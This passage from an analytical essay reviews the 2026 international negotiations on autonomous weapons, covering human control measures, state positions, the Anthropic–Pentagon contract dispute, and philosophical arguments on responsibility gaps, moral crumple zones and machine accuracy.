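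The ICRC took a position between the two. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In the city, a crew could control the effects by limiting the search to a street it was watching, or by keeping a link that let it abort the attack.

### Limits set before launch

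The crew exercises most practical control over a munition like this through what it fixes in advance. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE's 2023 report said states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, also listed the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself.

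Limits on area and duration reduce the opportunities for error. If objects that the munition would mistake for a target turn up at a steady rate, evenly spread, then:

expected false matches = rate × area × time

Suppose one such object appears per 500 square kilometres per hour (an invented rate). In a nine-hour search of 100 square kilometres, the munition would encounter 1.8 of them on average, with about an 83 percent chance of encountering at least one. Cutting the search to one hour lowers that chance to 18 percent, and also shrinking the area to 10 square kilometres lowers it to 2 percent. The munition encounters fewer objects it could misidentify, though it is no better at identifying radars. A shorter search also keeps the crew's information more current, because a photograph taken just before launch is a better guide to the next hour than to the next nine.

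The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. An object that is military only because of how it is used can become civilian again. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but has returned to ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes. The December draft restricted autonomous weapons to targeting "military objects". The July 2026 draft dropped this restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

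This limit protects people on the bus much better than people who live beside a target. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature wherever it stands, so the limit would allow both the launch over the city and the one at sea. Allowing only the launch at sea would require a limit on area or time, or a person watching the site.

A Harpy has a single warhead, so a limit on the number of attacks matters more when a crew launches many munitions or uses a drone that can fire repeatedly. The chair's later suggestions left out the number of engagements. Norway wanted it put back and called reauthorisation after a set number a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. If twenty munitions share a flaw and may make only two attacks between them before a person has to authorise more, the flaw can cause at most two wrong strikes before that authorisation. The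 reauthorisation would be a formality unless that person had a second drone or some other way to see what the two strikes hit.

Opponents of restoring the number argued that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered it. The larger disagreement was over whether any of these measures is compulsory. Israel regarded them as examples of practical tools and proposed that control "can include, where appropriate, the following". Canada also did not see them as obligations that must all be met. Pakistan didn't want states to choose among them at their convenience, and the ICRC considered every measure necessary, with the details varying from case to case. Norway described the chair's compromise wording as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

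The ICRC pointed out that the draft measures were already general. They gave no maximum area or time, and parts of them required only that a user be able to impose a limit. A commander who set a limit of 5,000 square kilometres and three days would have complied with a duty to set one, but whether that commander controlled anything would depend on what else was in the area.

Limits set in advance also work only if the weapon stays within them. The December draft therefore said that a system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. It also said that people must be able to deactivate the system in time, or the system must be able to neutralise itself. Israel wanted the rule on changes to cover only those that would violate IHL, because lawful updates might happen within preset technical bounds.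 This narrower rule would be harder to check before launch, because someone would first have to establish which changes the system could make and how each would affect its choice of targets.

### For and against binding rules

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. It proposes to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and to ban those that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such anti-personnel weapons would not risk violating the law. Its concern extends to combatants who are wounded or trying to surrender. A system that identifies fighters by their rifles may not detect that one of them is surrendering. The ICRC also worries that these weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups.

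Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, and that the user's functional understanding of the system is a key part of that control. Before the Review Conference in November, the coalition joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

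Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, on somewhat different grounds. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and expected these weapons to bring humanitarian advantages.

In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute post reports. The United States argues that IHL already requires judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, that fixed standards would hamper US forces against adversaries who ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable regardless.

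Pakistan's delegate identified a weakness in the American wording, saying that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. The officer who launches the munition over the city may have studied the map, consulted a lawyer and believed in good faith that the attack would be lawful, but that diligence gives the officer no way to stop the munition when a bus pulls up beside the radar.

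The argument about adversaries is stronger. A treaty could in principle bind the adversary too, but compliance would be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that doesn't, and the two look identical from outside. This is a serious problem for rules about how a weapon works. Limits on where a force uses the weapon and what it attacks can be checked against evidence on the ground, like any other rule on attacks.

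According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the GGE's consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. Türkiye also holds that "must" in the report reflects obligations a state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this view the report could not impose that treaty's duties on it.

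Türkiye's statement is hard to fault as a reading of the report's legal effect. In the debate on the revised draft, recorded in another United Nations transcript, France said that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that the group was not developing new law. The ICRC told the group that control over a weapon's effects stems from existing rules. But if the duty already exists, Türkiye's statement doesn't reduce it. States would still have to settle what existing law requires of a crew whose munition has been over a city for hours, and they plainly disagree about that.

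### What the states agreed in 2026

The GGE made concessions to reach consensus on its final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and with restricting systems that cannot comply. But it blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

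Some of these cuts seem to have come very late. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how a system is used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This preserves something of the tracing condition, but it is a weak substitute without predictability or reliability, because people can understand that a weapon is erratic.

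Human Rights Watch also says the report narrowed the relevant law to IHL. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", may cover more than IHL. Norway had interpreted a similar American proposal as including human rights law so far as it applies in war.

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so this majority cannot open negotiations if others object.

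The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by the Turkish outlet A News. The previous year's resolution was more cautious, asking the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025). These resolutions do not bind the CCW, but they make it harder to present the demand for rules as the concern of a few governments.

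The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding text.

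The mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the group formulated elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. The new group has to produce the instrument. That instrument could still be a political declaration, and the states that resisted binding rules in 2026 will take part in deciding its form.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

While governments argued over a treaty, Anthropic, which makes the language model used in Maven, tried to restrict by contract the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute post. OpenAI then reached its own agreement, which referred to existing policy requirements for human control. In May 2026, Lyngaas wrote that Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in a legal battle.

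US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a right to "any lawful use" could include them, while Anthropic's terms would have been stricter than the government's. The Pentagon can argue that an elected government should set the rules of war, and that a unit cannot consult a supplier's terms in the middle of an operation. A supplier can reply that it may know better than its customer where the software fails. A contract is a fragile form of control because it covers only one company's product, and the customer can buy another.

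### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Many who want people to keep control give responsibility as the reason. The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers cannot justly bear it for choices they could neither predict nor control, if they were open about that risk.
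3. Nor can the commander, whose orders did not determine which target the weapon picked.
4. Nor can the machine, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. There is no other candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

The argument concerns weapons that meet Sparrow's definition, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote. These weapons are so complex that, even when they work perfectly, "some uncertainty" remains about what they will attack and why. That uncertainty supports the second and third premises.

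The most obvious reply is that a commander who knows a weapon is unpredictable and sends it over a city has risked other people's lives and can be held responsible for taking that risk. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle into fog is responsible for whoever gets hit, even without having chosen that person. On this view, greater unpredictability gives the commander more to answer for, so the third premise fails in the very cases that look worst.

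The reply leaves a smaller gap. Suppose engineers have tested a weapon thoroughly and the commander keeps it within sensible limits, but it strikes a fishing boat whose radar resembles a warship's. Everybody took reasonable care, so there may be nobody to blame. Critics of the first premise say that such deaths already happen in war. A guided bomb's fin can snap through no one's fault, and few people conclude that guided bombs are impermissible. Sparrow's defenders can answer that a broken fin doesn't select a target, whereas an autonomous weapon does, and the law expects somebody to be responsible for that task.

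Both sides are partly right, because "responsibility" covers several things. Blame and punishment require a person who did wrong, and Sparrow's gap concerns blame. A duty to investigate, explain the strike, compensate the family and correct the fault can fall on a state or an armed force even if no individual did wrong. In the fishing boat case, a government could meet all of these duties, although it may choose not to. The larger worry may be that an armed force will blame the software to avoid them.

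Another proposal is to close the responsibility gap in advance by having a commander formally accept responsibility for everything a weapon does. This ensures that someone is formally responsible, but it does not make it fair to punish the commander for something nobody could have foreseen.

### The moral crumple zone

The person recorded as responsible for a decision can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". As the human nearest to an automated system, that person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

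The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 is a plausible example, if Hawley is right that the crews did what the Army trained them to do. Another would be an officer who has 20 seconds for each name on a list. If the list is wrong, an investigator will find that officer's approval on record, but the file may not mention the people who chose the cut-off score, decided which evidence the screen would show and demanded so many targets.

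Elish's warning applies to control standards as well as to machines. A rule that merely requires a human decision before each attack would provide someone to blame, and it could create many crumple zones. Sparrow fears that nobody will be responsible, while Elish fears that the wrong person will be held responsible. A standard can address both concerns only if the person who approves an attack has the time, information and authority to refuse it, and if the record also includes the people who set the conditions.

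Both problems can arise without autonomous weapons. In the Minab school case, an analyst apparently had doubts but other people had the authority, so it may be unjust to blame either the analyst or those people for everything that went wrong. The GGE's December draft called for a responsible chain of command and internal investigations of incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those measures would be just as useful for strikes in which software only proposed the target.

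### Whether a more accurate machine would need human control

The strongest argument against all these standards is that they could lead to more deaths. Ronald Arkin, whose early work Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise, pointed to human soldiers' poor record of obeying the laws of war. He suggested that "ethically restrained" weapons might do better, since engineers could program them to hold fire more readily and they would feel no fear, anger or frustration. Suppose, for illustration, that people choose the wrong target in ten of every hundred attacks and a machine would do so in five. Anyone who insists on a human decision would then have to justify the five additional wrong attacks.

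Arkin did not take success for granted. He listed "daunting problems" to solve first, including perception good enough to discriminate between targets. No public test shows that a machine has reached this point for attacks on people or inhabited buildings. But his claim is conditional on solving these problems, so the lack of evidence today does not refute it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini assign people three roles in controlling weapons. A person is a fail-safe who catches the machine's errors, an "accountability attractor" who can answer for the attack, and a moral agent who makes the decision about a human life. Greater machine accuracy directly affects only the fail-safe role. Even there, it doesn't by itself make the person unnecessary, because a less accurate person can still improve the machine's decisions if the two make different mistakes and the person has separate evidence.

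The objection from accountability is that someone must answer for the five wrong attacks in a hundred that remain, whether or not a human decision is more often right. Having somebody to punish would alone be a poor reason to accept five more wrong attacks, but accountability also helps to measure and limit errors. The error rate is known only if investigators examine strikes and report honestly, and it stays at five in a hundred only if somebody has to fix the problems they find. The coalition in Iraq seems to have missed most of its own mistakes, and a force with no one answerable for its machines would have even less reason to look. Accountability therefore helps make a claim of accuracy believable. It requires people to be responsible for the weapon, but not necessarily someone to approve every shot.

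Some people object to autonomous weapons on grounds of human dignity. They argue that a decision to kill someone should come from a person who can grasp what it means to end a life, and that a machine matching a human being to a target profile treats that person as a set of measurements. This objection would apply even if the machine worked perfectly, and it covers lawful targets as well as civilians.

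Critics reply that existing ways of killing have little dignity either. An artillery crew doesn't see its victims, a mine kills whoever sets it off, and a soldier may kill in rage. They argue that a villager asked beforehand would surely prefer a lower risk of death to the assurance that a human being had considered the decision to kill. This reply is strong when the machine really is more accurate and civilians' lives depend on that accuracy. It is weaker when the machine is no more accurate, and it doesn't show that the villager's preference determines what a state may do to an enemy soldier. The dignity objection supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it gives almost no reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

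The argument from accuracy has another gap, because some targeting judgements have no known answer to measure a machine against. Testers can check whether a machine correctly identifies a radar, but not whether it correctly decides that destroying the radar is worth the expected deaths of six people next door. Two conscientious commanders may disagree about that, and IHL leaves the judgement to them. A machine could be trained to imitate commanders' judgements, but a high score would show only that it agreed with the commanders who supplied them. Norway's delegate made the related point that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts.

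If a machine were proven accurate, there would be less reason to have a person approve each attack in the last few seconds, particularly when the target is military equipment far from civilians. People would still need to decide what the machine may attack, where and for how long, because its accuracy would have been measured under particular conditions and someone has to make sure it is used only under those conditions.

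Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets as the default, with lower levels only for specific weapons and uses that states have accepted by international agreement. This default fits the available evidence on attacks in cities. Applied strictly to missile defence, it would require states to get international agreement for systems they already rely on. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that no state has challenged Israel's Iron Dome or the German MANTIS system in international talks, so an exception for those might be easy to agree. An exception for Harpy would be harder, and states might have to write one that covers its use at sea but not in cities.
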